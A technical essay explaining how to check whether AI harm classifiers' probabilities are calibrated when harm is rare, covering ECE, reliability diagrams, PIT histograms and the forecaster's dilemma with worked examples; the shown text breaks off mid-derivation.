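# Checking harm probabilities on the cases where harm occurred

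## What a calibrated harm probability is

A harm classifier is a model that assigns each output of an AI system a probability of being harmful. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block outputs and to choose which ones a person should review. They can also add up the probabilities to estimate how many harmful outputs to expect. Can we test those probabilities using only the outputs that reviewers labelled harmful?

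A harm probability is a claim about many cases, including harmless ones. Among harmful outputs alone, the share of harm is 100 per cent whatever the classifier predicted. There is still good reason to want a separate check on those outputs, because harm is rare in ordinary use. A check over all outputs mostly tests harmless ones, while the serious mistakes are among the harmful ones. Weather forecasters had the same problem with extreme weather and developed the conditional PIT histogram to deal with it, but that tool makes sense only with an exact definition of "calibrated".

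### What a harm classifier takes in and puts out

A guard model is a harm classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish between prompt classification, where the guard model receives only the user's text, and response classification, where it receives both the user's text and the reply and classifies the reply. Most guard models are themselves language models that generate a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", then name the type of harm.

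The probability behind that verdict has to be calculated from the model's raw scores. Before a language model emits a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it might emit. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label words, exponentiate them, and divide the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both. If "safe" has a logit of 5 and "unsafe" a logit of 2, the harm probability is e² / (e² + e⁵), or about 0.047. This number measures the weight the model gives to "unsafe" relative to "safe", and the calculation doesn't guarantee that 4.7 per cent of such outputs are harmful.

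Commercial services return similar output. The model behind OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 harm categories. For a still from a war film, the guide lists a violence score of 0.86, with the flag on, and a graphic-violence score of 0.38, with the flag off. Each score belongs to a separate yes-or-no question, since the two add up to more than 1 and so cannot be shares of a single distribution. OpenAI describes the scores as the model's "confidence" and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their measurements because they did not consider the scores straightforwardly probabilities.

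Three kinds of label are easy to confuse. A yes-or-no label records whether an output is harmful, a harm type records what kind of harm it is, and severity records how bad it is on a graded scale. The content filters in Microsoft's Foundry platform use both type and severity. They grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately as safe, low, medium or high. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines a separate four-level severity scale for each of its 11 harm topics. For invasions of privacy, level 3 covers harm to an individual and level 4 covers harm to a group.

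A severity scale does not always line up with the yes-or-no label. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked at the severity of unsafe responses only, and the lowest of their four grades was "negligible". A response could therefore be unsafe and negligibly harmful at the same time. (Their grades also mixed in how likely real-world harm was, which is a different thing from how bad the content is.)

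*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from the Qwen Team that sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. The report presents these as severity levels, but "controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The team produced the label by training one set of models to be strict and another to be lenient, and marking as controversial whatever the two sets disagreed on. The middle level therefore reflects disagreement at least as much as lower severity. Users can count controversial content as either unsafe or safe. Both choices are defensible, but they give different harm rates (the share of all outputs that are harmful), so a harm probability can only be right relative to a labelling rule.

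### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Suppose the rule is fixed and every label is yes or no. A harm classifier is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives harm probability p, a share p turn out harmful, and this holds for every p it uses. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, put it in terms of email: a prediction of "70% chance of spam" should be spam 70 per cent of the time. In symbols, with f(X) for the probability given to output X and Y = 1 for harm:

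P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p.

The vertical bar in the condition means that all outputs with the same predicted probability are grouped, harmful and harmless together, before the harmful ones are counted. A single output therefore cannot show whether the probabilities are calibrated. If an output with a harm probability of 0.002 proves harmful, that is not by itself evidence of error, since about two in every thousand such outputs should be harmful.

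Calibration is useful when someone has to act on the probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues set the cut-off at the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from one false alarm and one miss. If letting a harmful output through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. This rule is optimal when the probabilities are calibrated, and an operator who later weighs the two errors differently only has to change the cut-off.

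A calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that gives every output a probability of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the harmful ones. It lacks what Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call discrimination, the ability to give higher values to the cases where the event happens. A classifier can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Halving every probability from a calibrated classifier destroys its calibration but doesn't affect discrimination, because the order of the outputs stays the same. A published accuracy figure may therefore not measure calibration. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each harm category, which depends only on the order of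 the scores. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the diagram with 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The forecasts are grouped into bins ten percentage points wide, and the share of rainy days in each bin is plotted against the forecast. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent, so that point lies above the diagonal, meaning that rain came more often than predicted. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 per cent, or 23 per cent, so that point lies just below the diagonal.

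Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, ignoring its sign; then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs have a harm probability of 0.05 and the other 100 have 0.5. If 63 of the 900 (0.07) and 40 of the 100 (0.40) are harmful, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.10, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also gives a stricter measure for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, 0.10 in this example.

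ECE has two weaknesses that matter for harm. The first is that it depends on where the analyst draws the bins. In a review quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, Arrieta-Ibarra and others write that this choice "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not. Dimitriadis and colleagues remove the choice with a method that sorts the cases by predicted probability and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the prediction rises, until the frequencies never decrease. Each run of cases with the same frequency then serves as a bin.

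The other weakness is in which probability gets binned. Guo and colleagues defined calibration on confidence, meaning the probability of whichever label the model chose, and Liu and colleagues did the same when they computed the ECE of nine guard models. An output with a harm probability of 0.1 counts as "harmless, confidence 0.9" and shares a bin with outputs whose harm probability is 0.9. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and that 20 per cent of the first and all of the second are harmful. The model's verdict is then right 80 per cent of the time on the first kind and 100 per cent on the second. Its average accuracy is 90 per cent, which matches the confidence of 0.9, even though both harm probabilities are wrong. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) confirms that even with only two possible labels, calibrated confidence is a strictly weaker property than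 a calibrated event probability. From here on, "calibrated" and "ECE" refer to the harm probability itself.

### The probability integral transform

Reliability diagrams suit events that either happen or don't. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters issue a whole distribution, and the standard check is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the observed value is 1.5, the PIT value is 0.84 because 84 per cent of the forecast distribution lies at or below 1.5. If the forecaster is calibrated, 84 per cent of PIT values should fall below 0.84, 10 per cent below 0.10, and so on, so over many forecasts they should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

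*The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python library `scores`, shows this with 10,000 simulated forecasts. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a new random mean. A forecaster who issues exactly that distribution gets a flat histogram: with 20 bars, each holds between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent of the values. If the forecast mean is 0.3 too high, too many values are close to 0. If the forecast is too narrow, too many outcomes land in its tails and the histogram is U-shaped. A forecaster who ignores the changing mean and always issues the long-run distribution also gets a flat histogram, for the same reason that the classifier with its constant 0.001 was calibrated.

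The method must be adjusted when the forecast puts positive probability on a single value, as a rainfall forecast does on "no rain". The tutorial creates an example by replacing every negative outcome with zero. The cumulative probability then jumps at zero, and taking its value at the top of the jump makes even the ideal forecaster look bad, with about 19 per cent of the values in the top tenth of the range. Spreading each value evenly over the jump corrects this.

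A yes-or-no outcome is nothing but jumps. Write 0 for a harmless output and 1 for a harmful one. With harm probability p, the cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 1 − p at "harmless" and from 1 − p to 1 at "harmful". Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give the general definition, which draws a random point within whichever jump belongs to the outcome. For harm it comes to this:

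- a harmless output gets a random value between 0 and 1 − p;
- a harmful output gets a random value between 1 − p and 1.

This tests calibration because, for outputs with the same p, the histogram has height 1 throughout only if p equals q, the share that is really harmful. The harmless outputs, a share 1 − q, spread over a strip of width 1 − p, so the histogram there has height (1 − q)/(1 − p). The harmful ones spread over a strip of width p, where the height is q/p. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the top tenth of the histogram has height 2 and the rest has height 0.89.

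In practice the histogram pools outputs with many different values of p. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, errors in opposite directions cannot cancel, so the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform if and only if every probability is calibrated. This is because each value of p puts its step at 1 − p, where no other value of p can fill it in. The result does not hold for three or more possible outcomes, and their counterexample has a forecaster whose PIT values are uniform but whose probabilities are wrong. Even for yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem concerns the exact distribution, whereas a histogram with 20 bars merges all the steps that fall within one bar.

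The randomisation also has a drawback. A harmful output's position within its strip is random, so its PIT value gives no information beyond p. If p is 0.002, the value lies between 0.998 and 1. For a classifier that gives low probabilities, a plot of only the harmful cases will therefore show values clustered near 1, whether or not the classifier is calibrated.

### Three groups of outputs

In an invented example used throughout, a classifier assigns one of three harm probabilities to each of 100,000 outputs. Reviewers then label every output correctly.

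| Group | Outputs | Harm probability | Harmful cases expected | Harmful cases found | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 0.0002 | 18 | 54 | 0.0006 |
| B | 9,000 | 0.002 | 18 | 18 | 0.002 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.064 | 64 | 28 | 0.028 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.001 (average) | 100 | 100 | 0.001 |

The expected numbers are the group sizes multiplied by the probabilities. They are correct for the total and for group B, but outputs in group A are harmful three times as often as predicted, and those in group C less than half as often. More than half of all the harmful outputs are in the group with the lowest harm probability.

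An operator using the earlier cut-off of 0.01 would block group C and release the rest. Correct probabilities would lead to the same decision, since 0.028 is above the cut-off and 0.0006 is below it. But the operator would expect 36 harmful outputs among those released, when there are actually 72.

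## How overall checks miss errors about rare harm

The classifier in the three-group example makes serious errors in groups A and C, yet the usual checks on all 100,000 outputs show almost nothing wrong.

### The total and the ECE

The simplest check is the occurrence ratio, the number of harmful cases observed divided by the sum of the predicted harm probabilities. Here it is (54 + 18 + 28) / (18 + 18 + 64) = 100/100 = 1, the ideal value, because group A had 36 more cases than predicted and group C had 36 fewer. Resin and colleagues call this property marginal calibration and show that it is strictly weaker than calibration, even for yes-or-no outcomes.

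The ratio does catch errors that all go in the same direction. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, summed predicted wildfire probabilities for a region of Alberta where fires made up 0.06 per cent of the training records. They had removed most of the no-fire records before training their models. Even after the standard correction for this removal, settings that should have made no difference changed the predicted total, and the highest total was more than 40 per cent above the lowest.

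For the ECE, take each group as a bin and multiply its share of the outputs by its gap:

- A: 0.90 × |0.0006 − 0.0002| = 0.00036
- B: 0.09 × |0.002 − 0.002| = 0
- C: 0.01 × |0.028 − 0.064| = 0.00036

The ECE is therefore 0.00072, or 72 miscounted cases in 100,000. This is a very low score, but ECE cannot be large when harm is this rare. A bin's miscount is at most the number of harmful cases expected there plus the number found, so any classifier that also expects 100 harmful cases in total has an ECE of at most (100 + 100)/100,000 = 0.002. A classifier that gave every output a probability of zero would score only 0.001, and one that gave every output 0.001 would score a perfect 0. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also points out this last weakness. It says that a very high ECE is still a sign of trouble, but that is little help here because the maximum is 0.002.

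Even the ECE of 0.00072 can disappear, depending on the number of bins. *JUCAL* uses 15 bins of equal width, so its first bin runs from 0 to 0.067 and would contain all three groups. The average prediction and the harm rate in that bin are both 0.001, so the ECE is exactly 0. With 20 bins, group C moves into the second bin and the ECE is 0.00072 again. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate the same dependence by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

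Stricter versions of the measure still largely miss the error in group A. The maximum calibration error is 0.036 and comes from group C. Group A's gap is 90 times smaller, although it involves just as many harmful cases. If the gaps are squared before averaging, group A contributes 0.9 × 0.0004² and group C 0.01 × 0.036², so group A accounts for about 1 per cent of the total.

### The PIT histogram

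If the classifier were calibrated, a ten-bar histogram of the outputs' random PIT values would have about 10,000 values in each bar. A harmful output's value lies above 1 − p, and every p here is below 0.1, so all the harmful outputs fall in the top bar, which runs from 0.9 to 1. A harmless output falls there with probability (0.1 − p)/(1 − p).

| Group | Harmful, in top bar | Harmless, in top bar | Total | Total if calibrated |
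|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 89,946 × 0.0998/0.9998 = 8,978.4 | 9,032.4 | 9,000 |
| B | 18 | 8,982 × 0.098/0.998 = 882.0 | 900.0 | 900 |
| C | 28 | 972 × 0.036/0.936 = 37.4 | 65.4 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 9,897.8 | 9,997.8 | 10,000 |

The top bar is 2.2 values short, or 0.02 per cent. Chance alone typically moves it by √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95 values (1 per cent). The shortfall would reach twice the chance variation only at about 740 million outputs.

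### Why a uniform PIT still guarantees calibration

This seems to conflict with Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem that, for yes-or-no outcomes, PIT values are exactly uniform only if the probabilities are calibrated (Theorem 2.12 in their 2011 preprint, though later papers cite it as Theorem 2.11). Their proof shows where in the histogram the errors are.

Write q(x) for the share of outputs with harm probability x that are really harmful. The histogram for these outputs alone has a step at 1 − x, where its height changes by

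q(x)/x − (1 − q(x))/(1 − x) = (q(x) − x) / (x(1 − x)).

The step goes up if the probability is too low, goes down if it is too high, and vanishes if it is right.

Next, pool all the outputs and compare the histogram's height u at two points, z and z + δ. Outputs whose step lies outside this interval have the same height at both points, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is the sum of the steps inside the interval, each weighted by the share of outputs that have that probability:

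u(z + δ) − u(z) = ∫ (q(x) − x) / (x(1 − x)) dH(x), for x between 1 − z − δ and 1 − z.

Here H is the distribution of the predicted probabilities. If the PIT values are uniform, the left side is zero for practically every z and δ, so the weighted errors must add up to zero over every interval of predicted probabilities. The same is then true of any set built from such intervals, including the set of all x where q(x) is greater than x. But the weighted errors in that set are all positive, so they can add up to zero only if the classifier has zero chance of predicting a probability in it. The same argument rules out predicted probabilities that are too high, so q(x) = x.

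Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, spell out the case where the probability is exactly 0 and the formula would divide by zero. A harmful output with that probability has a PIT value of exactly 1, but uniformly distributed values would not pile up at a single point. The classifier that always answers zero has an ECE of only 0.001, yet it would put 100 PIT values at 1.

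In the three-group example, the exact histogram has two steps. Its height drops from 1.00002 to 0.994 at 0.936, because group C's probabilities are too high. It doesn't change at 0.998, because group B is calibrated. It jumps to 2.79 at 0.9998, because group A's probabilities are too low. A bar covering only the range from 0.9998 to 1 would hold 56 values, compared with 20 for a calibrated classifier, a difference of about eight times the chance variation.

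That bar is 500 times narrower than an ordinary one. The ordinary top bar barely changes in height because it combines the narrow bar's surplus of 36 values with a shortfall of 38 between 0.936 and 0.9998.

Narrower bars would still not reveal the error in group C. The group's shortfall of 38 values is spread over a range that should hold 6,380, most of them from harmless outputs in groups A and B. Chance variation in that count is about 77, or twice the shortfall. So with 100,000 outputs, only one of the two errors is visible, even to someone who knows where to look.

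### Reliability diagrams with logarithmic bins

A reliability diagram avoids this mixing because it groups outputs by predicted probability. Group C has 28 harmful cases, but the classifier predicted 64. That difference of 36 is nearly five times the chance variation of about 7.7 cases. Group A has 54 harmful cases, but the classifier predicted 18.

To show this, the diagram needs bins that grow by a constant factor. Bins from 0.0001 to 0.001, from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.1 hold one group each. If both axes are also logarithmic, distance from the diagonal measures a ratio, so group A's point lies a factor of 3 above it and group C's a factor of 2.3 below. Ten bins of equal width would put all three groups in the first bin, giving a single point on the diagonal at 0.001 on both axes.

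Weather forecasters already use uneven bins. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) sorts probabilities "strongly skewed towards zero" into 101 narrow bins, then merges these into a few that are about equally full. No merged bin may be wider than 0.1, because otherwise the few high forecasts would all fall into one bin. This is still too coarse for rare harm, because even the narrow bins are a hundredth wide and would put groups A and B together. Equally full bins don't solve the problem either. With ten bins of 10,000 outputs, the last would combine groups B and C, although one is calibrated and the other badly miscalibrated. The merging method of Dimitriadis and colleagues would keep all three groups apart, because the harm rate rises from A to B to C.

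A real classifier produces thousands of different probabilities, so each bin contains many of them and opposite errors within a bin can still cancel. Finer bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer cases in each. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists nearly empty bins as a weakness of ECE, because the gap between predicted and observed rates in those bins is undefined or very noisy.

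In a simulation by Strähl and Ziegel, one forecaster always named the correct one of five ranges for an event's probability, and a second named a range based on partial information. The test sorted the outcomes into 25 groups, one for each pair of ranges. The first forecaster passed only if the observed frequency in every group that occurred fell within the first forecaster's range for that group. With 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster passed only 11 per cent of the time, because some groups were almost empty. A pass rate of 99 per cent required 5 million outcomes.

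### Three or more outcomes

The theorem does not extend to graded outcomes such as severity. The table below shows a counterexample by Gneiting and Ranjan, with severity grades in place of the outcomes 0, 1 and 2. The classifier issues each of the two forecasts for half of the outputs.

| | Harmless | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast, predicted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First forecast, actual | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
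| Second forecast, predicted | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second forecast, actual | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The histogram's height over each outcome's strip is again the actual frequency divided by the predicted one. For the first forecast, it is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 between 0 and 0.5, and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 between 0.5 and 1. For the second, it is 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half, because the mild and severe probabilities are too low by the same factor. The two histograms average to 1 everywhere. Yet the classifier predicts severe harm for 12.5 per cent of outputs on average, while 18.75 per cent are actually severe.

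The proof fails when harm is graded because different forecasts can share a step. With a yes-or-no outcome, all outputs with a step at 0.5 have the same harm probability, and only their combined harm rate has to match it. If the grades were merged into "harmful", both forecasts in the table would give harm a probability of 0.5 and would be calibrated, since half of all the outputs are harmful. With the grades, the forecasts differ, but both still have a step at 0.5, and one goes down by exactly as much as the other goes up.

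In this example, a reliability diagram for severe harm would reveal the error by showing a predicted probability of 0.25 and an observed frequency of 0.375. Resin and colleagues construct an example whose errors are harder to detect, using six equally common forecasts of a three-way outcome. Three of the forecasts give the top outcome a probability of 0.2, but it occurs 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The average is 20 per cent, so the point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The same is true for every other probability given to the top outcome and for every probability given to the bottom outcome. The forecasts also have uniform PIT values. The errors can be found by grouping the cases by the whole forecast, or by checking double PIT calibration, a newer test for discrete outcomes.

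Errors can also cancel in forecasts of continuous quantities. The standard example is the "unfocused" forecaster. The outcome comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean μ that changes from case to case. The forecaster knows μ but always issues a wrong forecast, an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by 1, with a coin toss deciding whether the shift is up or down. When the shift is upwards, the median of the forecast is 0.5 too high, so 69 per cent of outcomes fall below it. When the shift is downwards, 31 per cent do. Overall, exactly half of the PIT values are below 0.5, and the share below any other level likewise equals that level.

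Strähl and Ziegel simulated 10,000 such forecasts and sorted them into four groups by the true mean. The histogram stayed flat in all four, so knowing the true mean doesn't help detect the error. It appears only if the cases are sorted by the direction of the forecaster's shift.

A forecaster can therefore have a flat histogram and still make large errors about extremes. In this set-up, outcomes above 3 occur in 1.7 per cent of cases, but the unfocused forecaster gives them an average probability of 2.9 per cent.

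### Does imbalance itself make calibration worse?

Rarity may make errors larger as well as harder to see. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated two classes of data points scattered around different centres. They trained a classifier that puts the widest possible gap between the classes, turned its scores into probabilities, and varied the share of the rare class. As the rare class became rarer, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and actual frequency grew in runs with 100 training examples and 200 features, repeated 100 times. The predicted probabilities were also increasingly too high in reliability diagrams from runs with 1,000 examples and 500 features.

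Part of their explanation is overfitting. With enough features, a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly by moving the difficult ones to the edge of the gap between the classes. In a run where the rare class made up 15 per cent of 10,000 examples, more than half of that class ended up at the edge. New examples aren't moved this way, so the classifier does much worse on the rare class than its training results suggest. Lyu and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the probabilities rises with imbalance, but their evidence on calibration error comes only from simulations.

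The inflated probabilities also have a simpler cause. Before measuring calibration, Lyu and colleagues shifted the classifier's boundary so that it made errors equally often on both classes. At that setting, the constant term in its score approaches zero. The correct score contains the term log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of the rare class. That term is 0 when the classes are equally common and −6.9 when one case in a thousand is harmful. The shift alone would therefore inflate the probabilities more as π falls, and the simulations don't separate this effect from overfitting.

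Other models err in the opposite direction. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) examines TabPFN, a pretrained network that labels new rows of a table after reading labelled examples. Averaged over several datasets, its probabilities were well calibrated when the classes were balanced, but increasingly favoured the common class as the imbalance grew. A harm classifier with this error would give harm probabilities that are too low. Imbalance alone therefore doesn't determine the direction of the calibration error, and researchers often don't measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for adding artificial rare cases to training data, found that none of its 71 empirical studies reported a measure of calibration.

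Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. For their main model, the ECE averaged 2.08 per cent across conditions. Calculated separately, it was 49.20 per cent for patients who had the condition and 8.86 per cent for those who did not. They conclude that the overall figure hides severe miscalibration in the rarer class.

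The 49 per cent cannot support that conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated model can also score badly on this measure. Suppose the classifier in the three-group example had given exactly the right probabilities: 0.0006, 0.002 and 0.028. The average probability for the 100 harmful outputs would be (54 × 0.0006 + 18 × 0.002 + 28 × 0.028)/100, or about 0.0085. The share of harm among them is 1, so the classifier's "error" on harmful outputs would be 99 per cent.

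Raising probabilities also improves the measure, whether or not they were too low. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in training, the error among patients with those conditions fell, but the overall ECE rose from 2.08 to 4.88 per cent. A calibrated classifier can give harmful cases probabilities far below 1, so a check on these cases has to compare their probabilities with the ones such a classifier would give.

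## How to check calibration on harmful cases only

Scoring forecasts only on the harmful cases is the simplest check, but it rewards exaggeration. The conditional PIT histogram avoids this problem by first turning each forecast into a forecast about harmful cases only. That step removes the harm probability from the test, so the histogram has to be used with a second check.

### The forecaster's dilemma

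In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the scientists' acquittal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how people judge forecasters only after a disaster. Under those conditions, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The forecaster's dilemma is whether to forecast honestly or to exaggerate the risk and look better after a disaster.

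They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and mean μ, and μ is drawn for each case from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The long-run forecaster ignores μ and issues the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows μ but shifts the correct distribution up by 2.5. For each forecaster, the table gives the average error of the central value and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty that compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower is better for both.

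| Forecaster | Error, all cases | Error, outcomes above 1.64 | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist is the best.

This happens because an outcome as high as 2 usually requires both a high μ and a large chance deviation, and nobody can forecast the deviation. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's central value averages 0.67, an error of 1.33, while the extremist's averages 3.17, an error of 1.17. If μ accounts for most of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster has the smaller error even on extreme outcomes. A check restricted to harmful outputs is therefore most misleading when harm is hard to predict.

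*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the forecaster's incentive to exaggerate with a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. People ask whether the demand forecast was any good on that day, but not on days when strawberries are left over. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of extreme demand therefore gets credit when it occurs and isn't blamed for the false alarms.

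The mathematics is short. A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a penalty to forecast F when the outcome is y. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe. In a separate 2011 paper on weighted scores, Gneiting and Ranjan showed that a proper rule stops being proper once it is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If outcomes have density g, the expected weighted penalty is

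∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected penalty when outcomes have density g_w(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz. Since S is proper, the best forecast is g_w instead of the true g. If we score only outcomes above a threshold, by setting w to 1 above it and 0 below it, the best forecast gives no probability to outcomes below the threshold.

When forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes are scored only on harmful outputs, the best forecast is a harm probability of 1 for every output. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. On harmful outputs alone, it is the average of (1 − p)², which is zero if p is always 1. Less extreme errors can also improve the score. In the three-group example, the classifier's Brier score on the 100 harmful outputs is 0.964. Replacing its probabilities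 with the correct ones raises the score to 0.983, which is worse, because group C's probability falls from 0.064 to 0.028. Over all 100,000 outputs, the correct probabilities score better, at 0.00099 against 0.00100.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, found this problem in real data. They trained sets of decision trees on 36 data sets in which the rare class made up between 2 and 47 per cent of cases. Three of their methods balanced the classes before training, by removing common cases, adding artificial rare ones, or both. A fourth kept the natural proportions. The balancing methods had better Brier scores on the rare class, but reliability diagrams showed that they overestimated its probability. The fourth method's points lay close to the diagonal on 21 of the 36. The paper concluded that the Brier score calculated by class "should be used with caution",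 and attributed the problem to the score being best at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. But the Brier score is proper over all cases, so the problem comes from separating the cases by outcome.

### Why the restricted PIT histogram is skewed

Sorting by outcome spoils calibration checks in the same way. Weather services often issue an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same day. They check its calibration with a rank histogram, the ensemble counterpart of the PIT histogram, which is based on how many simulations fall below each observed value. Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, "strongly advise against" sorting the cases by observed value before drawing a rank histogram.

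Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast instead, because a calibrated forecast remains calibrated within each group. But *Rank Histograms of Stratified Monte Carlo Ensembles* warns that sorted ensembles can look inconsistent with the outcomes even when the full set is consistent. For example, a small ensemble may have a low average by chance. Sorting by the average groups such ensembles together, and the outcomes in that group will tend to lie above them.

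Allen, Bhend and colleagues simulated how selecting cases by outcome affects the PIT histogram in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. They drew 100,000 outcomes from normal distributions with variance 1/3 and a mean μ that itself varied with variance 2/3. The forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution each time, so the ordinary PIT histogram was flat. The restricted PIT histogram, which plots the same PIT values only for outcomes above 1, was heavily skewed towards 1.

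The skew can be calculated. When the forecast is correct, its PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Dropping outcomes up to the threshold t removes all values up to F(t), the forecast probability of staying at or below t. A forecast can therefore contribute a value of u only if F(t) is less than u, and the height of the restricted histogram at u is

(share of forecasts with F(t) < u) / (share of outcomes above t).

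In this simulation, about 15.9 per cent of outcomes exceed 1. The histogram's height is 0.10 at u = 0.1, 0.70 at 0.5 and 2.4 at 0.9, and it approaches 1/0.159, or about 6.3, at the right-hand edge. A perfect forecaster produces this slope, so an analyst who expected a flat one would wrongly conclude that extreme outcomes were higher than forecast.

Looking only at the right-hand bars of the ordinary histogram doesn't help either, because an outcome above the threshold can have a low PIT value if the forecast was centered even higher. With μ = 2, an outcome of 1.2 has a PIT value of only 0.08.

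### Building the conditional PIT histogram

Suppose reviewers rate the severity of every output on a continuous scale and count an output as harmful if its severity is above t. The classifier's forecast for an output is now a whole distribution of severity, F, and its harm probability is 1 − F(t). (Yes-or-no labels provide no such scale.) The conditional PIT histogram takes four steps:

1. Choose the threshold t.
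2. Keep the outputs whose observed severity y is above t.
3. For each of them, calculate z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).
4. Plot the values of z in a histogram.

The third step distinguishes this check from the restricted histogram. The numerator is the forecast probability of a severity between t and y, and the denominator is the forecast probability of a severity above t. So z is the forecast probability that an output's severity is y or less, given that the output is harmful.

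Suppose two forecasts from the simulation, one with μ = 0 and one with μ = 2, are each followed by an outcome of 1.2. The first has F(1) = 0.958 and F(1.2) = 0.981, so z = 0.023/0.042, or about 0.55. The outcome is unusual under the forecast as a whole, but it is near the middle of the forecast's distribution above 1. The second has F(1) = 0.042 and F(1.2) = 0.083, so z is about 0.04. Most of this forecast's probability is well above 1, so 1.2 is near the bottom of its distribution above 1.

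If the forecaster is calibrated, the histogram is flat. Consider all the cases with the same forecast F, and suppose that their outcomes really do follow F. For any u between 0 and 1, z is at most u exactly when F(y) is at most F(t) + u(1 − F(t)). The ordinary PIT value F(Y) is uniform, so the probability that it lies between F(t) and that limit is the distance between them:

P(Y > t and z ≤ u) = u(1 − F(t)).

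The probability of exceeding the threshold at all is 1 − F(t). Dividing by it gives

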